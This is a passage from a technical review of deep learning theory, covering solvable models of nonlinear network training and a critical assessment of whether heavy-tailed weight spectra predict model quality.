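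Pathways with stronger correlations learn faster. In a pathway for two examples with the same label, the first two coordinates cancel and the correlation strength is 2Δ/4. In a pathway for a single example, it is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. In simulations by Jarvis and colleagues, a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons followed whichever gated network was faster, and it switched near Δ = 0.82. For Δ between 0 and 0.82, it learned a nonlinear boundary even though a plane would have separated the classes.

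In their larger task, Jarvis and colleagues present an item together with one of three contexts and ask for the item's properties, some of which depend on the context. Four pathways reproduced the network's loss and outputs. One was always on, and each of the other three was on in two of the three contexts, so none was specific to a single context. With four or five contexts, each specialized pathway was on in all contexts but one. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the network learns this arrangement because pathways that see more of the data learn faster. In their proof that it is the fastest arrangement, they narrow the possibilities to two and then compare those by simulation.

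In all these examples the gates are fixed from the start, which removes the hardest part of the problem. Someone also has to find the gates, either by proposing candidates, as in the XOR task, or by inspecting a trained ReLU network. With a second hidden layer, 100 runs no longer followed a single curve, because the weights aligned with the data at different times in different runs. The gated network showed a similar spread. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is uninformative when it needs many pathways, since these would be as hard to interpret as the original neurons.

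### Averaging over the gates

For Gaussian inputs, we can calculate the average effect of the gates without knowing which examples switch them. The numbers 0.41, 0.09 and 0.25 above depend only on the angle between two neurons. In teacher–student theory, the student's average error therefore depends only on its output weights and on the inner products among the student's and teacher's weight vectors. When the input dimension is large and every step uses a new example, these quantities follow deterministic equations. For a student with three hidden neurons and a teacher with two, the equations track 15 changing numbers, whatever the input dimension.

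In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) trace these equations to 1995 work by Saad and Solla and note that the equations reproduce the plateaus seen in training. The equations cover networks that are nonlinear in both data and weights, but one usually has to solve them numerically, and the number of inner products grows as the square of the width, reaching about 500,000 for 1,000 student neurons. Jarvis and colleagues object that the approach works best for unstructured Gaussian inputs and is hard to apply to data with more complex structure.

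Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, also average over gates, but track the geometry of the hidden layer. Suppose each image shows a red or blue square or circle. Among the red images, the mean hidden vector for squares minus the mean for circles gives a shape direction, and the same difference among the blue images gives another. Yang and colleagues call the cosine of the angle between these directions the abstraction of shape. When it is close to 1, a linear shape classifier trained only on red objects tends to work on blue ones.

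They first solve a linear network. They assume that the last layer is always at its best value for the current hidden layer, with a ridge penalty of 1/γ, and that the data treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. The modes are then shape, colour and an interaction between the two, plus an overall mean and leftover variation. If λ is a mode's strength in the hidden layer, q = γλ obeys

½q² + 2q + ln q = constant + 2γλₓλ_y t,

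where λₓ and λ_y are the mode's strengths in the inputs and the targets.

The formula explains a rise and fall in abstraction that also occurred in a trained convolutional network. Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape, so that abstraction is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). While q is small, the logarithm dominates and each mode grows exponentially. If λₓλ_y is larger for shape, shape grows faster than the interaction and abstraction approaches 1. Later q² dominates and every mode grows as √t. The interaction then regains some of its strength relative to shape, which lowers abstraction. The final ν is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and the targets. If ν is 1 in the inputs and 1/4 in the targets, its final value is 1/2 and abstraction ends at 1/3. Smaller initial weights keep abstraction near 1 for longer.

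For ReLU, Yang and colleagues take an infinitely wide hidden layer and assume that its weighted sums are Gaussian, which lets them replace the gates with averages they can calculate. This is a strong assumption to hold throughout training, because a gated update changes only some neurons, so a Gaussian distribution does not generally stay Gaussian. The resulting equations predict that ReLU networks depend more on the inputs than linear ones do. If the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always ends with perfect abstraction, but when shape and colour are equally strong, a ReLU network does so only if the interaction is no stronger than shape in the inputs.

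They also proved that under these assumptions ReLU never increases a positive abstraction. They tested a consequence of this by removing the activation function from one block of the language model Gemma 4 E2B. Abstraction rose for all 18 concepts tested, each a pair of languages, and the accuracy of linear classifiers rose by about one percentage point on average. The experiment supports the theorem about a single pass through the activation function but does not test the training equations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those equations would be hard to extend to deep nonlinear networks.

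### The first escape from small weights

The start of training is simpler than the rest, even in deep ReLU networks if the weights are very small. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how gradient flow leaves the saddle at zero. While the outputs are small, the loss is approximately a constant plus a linear function of the outputs. Without biases, doubling all the weights of a network with L layers multiplies its output by 2^L. The direction of the full weight vector therefore evolves the same way whatever its length, if we measure time suitably.

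The weights settle into a direction parallel to the gradient, called an escape direction, and then grow along it. As in linear networks with more than two layers, the waiting time increases as a power of one over the initial weight size.

In a deep linear network, every layer has approximately rank one during this first escape. Bantzis and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, the later layers of the fastest escape direction also have approximately rank one. At layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a constant times 1/√ℓ of the total sum of squares. The same bound limits how much ReLU changes the layer's weighted sums, so ReLU has little effect deep in the network. The early layers can have higher rank, and in one of their examples the first layer has rank two and the rest have rank one.

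The bound depends on the size of the inputs times the size of the initial error gradient, divided by the escape speed. If this ratio is 2, the bound on the share falls below 100% only after about 450 layers. The theorem therefore establishes a trend with depth but provides little information about a network with 20 layers. It also describes the fastest escape direction, while gradient flow from a particular start might settle on a slower one.

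Bantzis and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that after the first escape the network visits a sequence of saddles, as linear networks do. At each saddle they expect a rise in the bottleneck rank, a different measure of complexity from the one that rises in linear networks. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number of intermediate variables that the network's function can pass through. It can be small even when the early layers have high rank.

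### Replacing the neurons altogether

Turnbull and colleagues avoided tracking the gates by replacing the hidden layer with a model in which a matrix transforms the inputs, a fixed operation forms all products of the transformed inputs, and the last layer combines these products. For Gaussian inputs with small, unequal variances and a target made of a few polynomial terms, training this model reduces to what they call the feature ODE, a set of equations for a handful of numbers.

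For a target that is linear in one input, the equations involve only two numbers, a and b, and match Saxe and colleagues' equations for a single mode except for the constants. For quadratic targets, which linear theory cannot handle, the equations predict that the product zᵢzⱼ takes √2 times as many steps to learn as He₂(zᵢ), all else being equal. Here zᵢ and zⱼ are inputs rescaled to variance 1. Networks trained by gradient descent matched this ratio. For targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the predicted loss falls in three stages, and the measured loss did so at roughly the predicted times.

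The agreement surprised Turnbull and colleagues, because they did not derive the feature ODE from the network's equations by controlled approximations. The plotted comparisons for single-term targets used a shifted SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so they are not direct evidence about sharp gates. The model treats all neurons alike, so it cannot describe a network in which each neuron specializes in particular inputs. For some targets, the neurons clearly specialized with little effect on the loss, but for others the model's predictions became noticeably worse.

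### The open question

Simon and colleagues put this problem first in their list of open directions: "What are simple, solvable models of genuinely deep, nonlinear learning?" Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and kernel methods are nonlinear only in the data. Some special cases, including networks with quadratic activations, combine both kinds of nonlinearity, but no framework unites them. Simon and colleagues hope such a framework would also explain progressive sharpening and the effects of normalization, residual connections and attention.

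The models in this section each have some of the required properties.

| Model | Learns nonlinear functions | More than one hidden layer | What the theory provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | No | Yes | Whole trajectory, from special weights |
| ReLU on symmetric data | No | Conjecture only | Whole trajectory, from aligned weights |
| Two ReLU neurons, linear target | No | No | Convergence and its final rate |
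| Gated linear network | Yes | In one example | Trajectory, once the gates are known |
| Teacher–student equations | Yes | Not in the cases above | Average error, solved numerically |
| Abstraction in ReLU networks | Yes | No | Geometry of the hidden layer |
| Deep ReLU near zero weights | Yes | Yes | Fastest first escape direction |
| Feature ODE | Yes | No | Approximate loss curve |

A convincing answer would have to derive the gates, or whatever replaces them, from the data and the initial weights. The number of variables would also have to stay manageable as the network and dataset grow, since otherwise solving the equations is just another way to train the network. The answer should also cover a family of targets and depths. DMFT for wide nonlinear networks meets some of these conditions, but Bantzis and colleagues object that its equations for deep networks take a lot of computation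 to solve and are hard to interpret. They prefer the limit of very small weights because training in that limit breaks into simpler stages.

Exact solutions may also be the wrong goal. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning should prioritize accurate predictions of coarse statistics in typical cases over rigorous worst-case bounds. They compare such a theory to a map, which is useful because it omits detail. The feature ODE fits this view, and Jamie Simon co-wrote both papers. A researcher planning a training run may not need the state of every gate if a few equations can predict when the loss will drop.

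However, without a derivation, we don't know in advance when an approximation holds. By comparing their predictions with trained networks, Turnbull and colleagues learned that specialization can make the predictions inaccurate. But for symmetric data, we know in advance which assumptions make the gates cancel. Zhang and colleagues used that knowledge to show that some published findings about ReLU networks without biases are really findings about linear networks. An approximate law would be more useful if we could use solvable cases like these to find where it fails.

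## Reading the weight spectra of trained networks

The theories in the earlier sections predict a spectrum from known initial weights and data. Someone who downloads a trained model often has only the final weights, and may want to know how good the model is or whether one of its layers needs more training. The spectrum of these weights can be computed quickly and without data, so many researchers have tried to use it to answer such questions.

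### Fitting a bulk and a tail

Let W be a layer's n₁ × n₀ weight matrix, with n₁ no larger than n₀. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues λ of WWᵀ.
2. Estimate the noise level σ² and place the Marchenko–Pastur edge at σ²(1 + √r)², with r = n₁/n₀.
3. Count the eigenvalues above the edge.
4. Fit a power law, with density proportional to λ^(−α), to the k eigenvalues above some cutoff λ_min. The maximum-likelihood estimate is α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

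A smaller α means a heavier tail. Some papers leave out the leading 1, so their values are not directly comparable.

The outlier count depends on the estimate of σ². *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) estimated it from the untrained weights. In the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay above the resulting edge, compared with 76% after training on shuffled labels. That 76% cannot all be isolated outliers. The bulk itself had moved, and estimating σ² from the trained weights would give a lower count.

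The tail fit depends on the cutoff, λ_min. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) describes the common choice, the value that minimizes the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. It also warns that a straight line on a log-log plot may not indicate a power law, because a lognormal distribution can look similar.

The formula for α gives a value for any spectrum, even that of pure noise. For a large square matrix of independent entries, whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, fitting the top fifth of the eigenvalues gives α ≈ 4.0, and fitting the top tenth gives 6.5. For a matrix with four times as many columns as rows, fitting the top fifth gives 6.6. None of these spectra has a heavy tail, and α differs only because of the cutoff and the shape of the matrix.

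The tail of a real layer's spectrum also spans a narrow range, which makes it hard to distinguish a power law from other distributions. The top tenth of a 512-row layer's spectrum contains 51 eigenvalues. The largest is typically about seven times the cutoff if α is 3, and only about twice the cutoff if α is 6. For a typical trained network, Loftus found that the fitted α varied between 1.47 and 1.87 as the cutoff moved from the 70th to the 95th percentile.

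### The claim that heavy tails indicate quality

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney sorted the spectra of trained layers into phases. The spectrum starts as a random-like bulk. Eigenvalues then bleed out of its edge and separate into spikes, the bulk starts to decay, and finally the whole spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. They treat rank collapse, where many eigenvalues fall to zero, as an additional phase. In the heavy-tailed phase, no eigenvalue size separates signal from noise, so counting outliers no longer makes sense. They call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization because they believe the correlations behind the tail act like a regularizer.

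*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) extended the survey to about 7,500 weight matrices from ImageNet models. Nearly all the large pretrained networks had heavy tails with small exponents (α), and the paper links smaller exponents to better generalization. According to later guidance, most layers of a well-trained model have α between 2 and 6, higher values indicate underfitting, and lower values indicate overfitting.

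Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) compared whole models by averaging α̂ = α log λ_max over the layers, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, recalculated these metrics for the same image classifiers and for newer ones. The table shows rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy, which should all be close to −1 if the theory is right. The last column shows a new metric, explained below.

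| Models | α̂ | α alone | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DenseNet, ResNet and VGG weights | −0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Current models without dropout or attention | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
| Current models with dropout | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

On the original models, α̂ does very well, but α alone has the wrong sign. The largest eigenvalue alone reaches −0.89, slightly better than α̂. The size of the weights therefore explains most of α̂'s success, and the shape of the tail adds little. On current weights for non-dropout models, even α̂ has the wrong sign. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned these weights so finely that they are in some sense over-regularized.

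### Tests by other groups

Loftus tested α in two controlled experiments. In the first, Loftus varied the fraction of random labels from 0 to 100% in 21 steps. The α of a middle layer predicted test accuracy with a cross-validated R² of 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best weight norm. In the second, Loftus used clean labels and trained 180 configurations that differed in width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. The R² for α was only 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the total weight norm. These networks all had accuracies between 91% and 99%, so there was little variation to predict. Loftus concluded that α detects bad labels but is not a general predictor of generalization. Using α to detect bad labels requires calibration on networks trained with known amounts of label noise.

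Model size can be a better predictor than the exponent α. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) tested predictors of how well foundation models perform on unfamiliar data, within groups that share an architecture and training strategy. The average absolute rank correlation was 0.448 for mean α and 0.686 for the number of parameters. Another fixed spectral metric reached 0.724, so these results are evidence against α more than against spectral metrics in general.

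A comparison in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2020) found that Martin and Mahoney's metric failed for networks with few layers and did not vary monotonically with the generalization error.

Weight spectra have worked better for less demanding uses. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the exponents of a model's layers as a fingerprint to identify the model it came from, and reports that they stay stable under noise and rescaling. The spectrum only has to be distinctive for this purpose. *HTMuon* (2026) goes further and modifies an optimizer to produce heavier tails.

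### The replies and the newer theory

Martin and Mahoney's *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) offers an explanation for some of the failures. It splits α̂ into its scale, log λ_max, and its shape, α, and tests both on models from a contest to predict generalization. It reports a Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within groups of similar models can disappear or reverse when the groups are pooled. By this account, scale and shape are complementary, and a poor pooled correlation does not refute either. However, anyone using a metric on an unfamiliar model then has to know which group the model belongs to.

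Mahoney (2025), in *Random matrix theory and modern machine learning*, also advises against testing on toy models, because low-quality models may behave differently from the best ones. This is a fair objection to relying on MNIST experiments, but it does not explain the results on current ImageNet models.

*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) is a newer attempt to give α and α̂ a theoretical foundation. It derives both using methods from statistical mechanics and proposes a further condition for ideal learning, which agrees well with α in a three-layer network and in large models.

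Wilson and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. They ask how probable the training targets are given the network's features, and show that, under certain assumptions, the final layer's weights are enough to compare models trained on the same data. With the best regularization strength, their free energy is a constant plus

½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

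Lower values of this metric should mean a better model. It is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal, so it favors an even spectrum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier tails are better. In their large-size limit, if the mean eigenvalue is fixed at its best value and none of the eigenvalues is bounded away from zero, the free energy falls as the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. They argue that trained weights cannot reach that law exactly because random weights would not fit the data.

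The free energy correlates well with accuracy for current image models without dropout or attention. For language models, the correlations are −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which for six models requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude.

Wilson and colleagues also report that an image classifier's test error is lowest when its spectrum reaches a predicted optimal heaviness. This agreement largely follows from how they set the regularization strength. They set it using the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error, so their formula puts the optimum at that same epoch. They acknowledge that they cannot yet choose the strength in advance.

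### Networks with the same function and different spectra

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, raise a more basic objection. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant b and dividing the next by b leaves every output unchanged. This can change λ_max by any amount, so λ_max cannot determine quality. The same objection applies to most of the other metrics, but not to α, which does not depend on scale.

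To test α, they used the fact that some layers of a trained network can be reset to their initial weights with almost no loss of accuracy. They trained 100 networks on MNIST, and the average α in each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Resetting a middle layer often left the accuracy intact but moved α far outside the recommended range. Conversely, when a layer received new random weights, the accuracy of many networks collapsed while that layer's α stayed around 5. They found similar problems in pretrained image and language models, including ResNet34, GPT-2 and Pythia-1B.

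The reset layers are untrained, so their bad scores are arguably correct. But the network did not need those layers to be trained, so their scores are a poor measure of its quality. The random layers with good scores are stronger evidence against α.

An exact version of the objection also applies to α. Multiplying the incoming weights of each ReLU neuron i by a positive number dᵢ and dividing its outgoing weights by dᵢ leaves the network's function unchanged. But if the dᵢ have a heavy-tailed distribution, the layer's spectrum acquires a heavy tail. The spectrum alone therefore cannot determine how well a network performs. It could still correlate with performance among networks trained in practice, since training does not produce arbitrary dᵢ, but the correlation would depend on the training method.

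### Information at the lower end

Tail fits ignore small singular values, but training can also work by suppressing a direction. An untrained layer with many more inputs than neurons has a bulk well above zero. If training removes the layer's output along one direction, an eigenvalue drops to zero and nothing appears above the bulk. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses a random matrix analysis of transformers to argue that the lower end of the spectrum is important. The free energy indirectly supports this, because its geometric mean is very sensitive to small eigenvalues and it outperformed the tail metrics on the current models without dropout or attention.

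### Where the tails come from

One explanation starts with the noise in SGD. With small batches, each step effectively multiplies the weights by a random factor. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, then adds a small random number. The weight usually shrinks over many steps, since one factor of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, but occasional runs of 1.5 make it very large. The probability that it exceeds a large value x falls only as 1/x.

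*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) develops this mechanism for the weights but leaves open whether it produces heavy-tailed spectra. Independent heavy-tailed entries would produce such spectra, and Guionnet and Piccolo's theory covers random layers with entries of this kind. However, Mahoney reports that the entries of real trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed even when their spectra are.

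*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports that the bulk of a small convolutional network's weight spectrum barely changed after training with large batches. As the batch size fell from 1,000 to 5, outliers appeared, followed by a heavy tail. This fits the noise account, but a batch size of 5 also means 200 times as many steps per pass through the data.

The same paper proposes a different explanation, in which the network's architecture and training constrain the eigenvectors. Its model weakens the usual repulsion between eigenvalues, and a parameter κ sets the strength of that repulsion. The spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law as κ goes to infinity and has a longer tail when κ is finite. For weight matrices, this tail eventually decays exponentially, so it is not a true power law. The model describes many trained spectra well, but κ is fitted to the spectrum,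 and the theory does not yet predict it from the training procedure.

A heavy tail can form without gradient noise. Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks on the full dataset at every step. The inputs were independent Gaussians, and the target depended on a single direction. The optimizer Adam first produced an outlier and later a heavy tail, while plain gradient descent produced no heavy tail at the settings tested. The networks with the heaviest tails did not consistently have the lowest test error.

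A heavy tail can be a sign of bad training. In Park and colleagues' model, learning rates that are too high produce outliers unrelated to the target and eventually a power-law spectrum.

### A solvable case with quadratic activations

The structure of the task is another possible source. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer and the activation function f(z) = z². The output depends on the weights W only through S, a multiple of WᵀW. Training with weight decay then amounts to estimating a target matrix S* from noisy examples, with a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of S.

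The spectrum of the learned S is obtained by adding a random symmetric matrix to S*, subtracting a threshold from every eigenvalue of the sum, and setting any negative results to zero. The random matrix's eigenvalues form a semicircle of radius 2δ, where δ is larger when there is more label noise or less data. The threshold grows with weight decay.

Suppose δ = 1 and S* has eigenvalues 3, 1.5 and 0.5, with the rest zero. An eigenvalue s above δ produces an outlier at s + δ²/s, so the first two appear at 3.33 and 2.17, above the noise edge at 2. The third is below δ and stays hidden in the bulk. Soft-thresholding at 2 removes the noise and shrinks the two outliers to 1.33 and 0.17. In this model, the bulk is learned noise, the outliers are learned features, and the hidden eigenvalues are features the network has not learned.

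If the ith eigenvalue of S* is proportional to i^(−γ), the learned spectrum changes with the number of examples m. With weak weight decay and very little data, almost all eigenvalues are zero. With more data, a bulk appears with a few outliers. Near m = n₀², the network fits so much noise that the bulk dominates and the test error peaks. As m grows further, the bulk shrinks and more outliers emerge. Once m is much larger than n₀^(1 + 2γ), which is a million for γ = 1 and n₀ = 100, the spectrum reproduces the whole target and has a heavy tail.

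Defilippis and colleagues see this as support for Martin and Mahoney, because in the heavy-tailed phase the error scales with m at the best possible rate. But the tail exponent in this phase is α = 1 + 1/γ, which depends only on the target. Doubling the data halves the error and leaves α unchanged. Too much weight decay can also give the same exponent with a larger error. A heavy tail in this model therefore indicates that the network has learned most of a power-law target, but α cannot rank two networks that have both done so.

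The theory describes the global minimum for Gaussian inputs but does not describe the training process. It also applies equations beyond the range where they are proven, although its predictions closely match simulations with up to 800 inputs.

### Telling the causes apart

All these mechanisms can produce similar tails, so fitting one more spectrum will not show which one caused them. An experiment would have to change one possible cause at a time while keeping the architecture, the number of steps and the final training loss as constant as possible. In their simplest forms, the accounts predict the following.

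| Source of the tail | Shuffle the trained weights | Train on the full batch | Use a target without a power law | Replace Adam with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise, through large entries | Tail remains | Tail disappears | Tail remains | Tail remains |
| Adam's updates | Tail disappears | Tail remains | Tail remains | Tail disappears |
| Power-law target | Tail disappears | Tail remains | Tail disappears | Tail remains |

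Liu's experiments cover part of this design. They show that Adam can produce a tail without noise or a power-law target, but not that Adam is the main cause of tails in large models. Lauditi and colleagues found that training reshapes the bulk in ImageNet classifiers and GPT-style models, but those runs combined Adam with many outputs.

When Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted labels, the finite-κ law still fitted its weights very well. A good fit to this law therefore does not show that a network has learned anything that generalizes.

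### A check on one layer

If a layer has 1,024 neurons and 4,096 inputs, and we rescale its weights to have variance 1/4,096, independent weights would give a bulk of eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25. We can then shuffle all the entries of the matrix at random, recompute the spectrum, and repeat this 100 times. Each shuffled copy has the same weights in a random arrangement. For each copy, we record the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and α using the same rule for the cutoff.

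If the real layer has eigenvalues above or below the range of all the copies, they come from how the weights are arranged. If the copies have an equally heavy tail, the layer's tail comes from a few very large weights. If the copies have no heavy tail but give about the same α, the exponent reflects only the shape of the matrix and the fitting rule.

Large outliers make this test too conservative because they raise the variance of the shuffled weights. The eigenvalues here add up to 1,024. If ten outliers of size 20 account for 200 of that, the remaining eigenvalues average 0.81, and the true noise edge is near 1.83. The shuffled copies would still give an edge of 2.25, so the test would miss an eigenvalue at 2. One can correct for this by removing the clear outliers from the matrix and repeating the test on what remains.

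Shuffling the weights within each row is also useful, because it preserves the total size of each neuron's weights. If the tail remains after this shuffle but not after the full one, it comes from differences in scale between neurons, which a ReLU network can compensate for in the next layer.

Testing whether the structure matters requires some data. One can remove the outlying components from the layer and measure how much the loss rises on held-out examples. For comparison, one can then add a random matrix to the original layer, with the same sum of squared entries as the removed components, and measure the loss again. Coeurdoux and colleagues showed that a learned signal can sink back into the bulk, so components from the bulk are worth testing in the same way.
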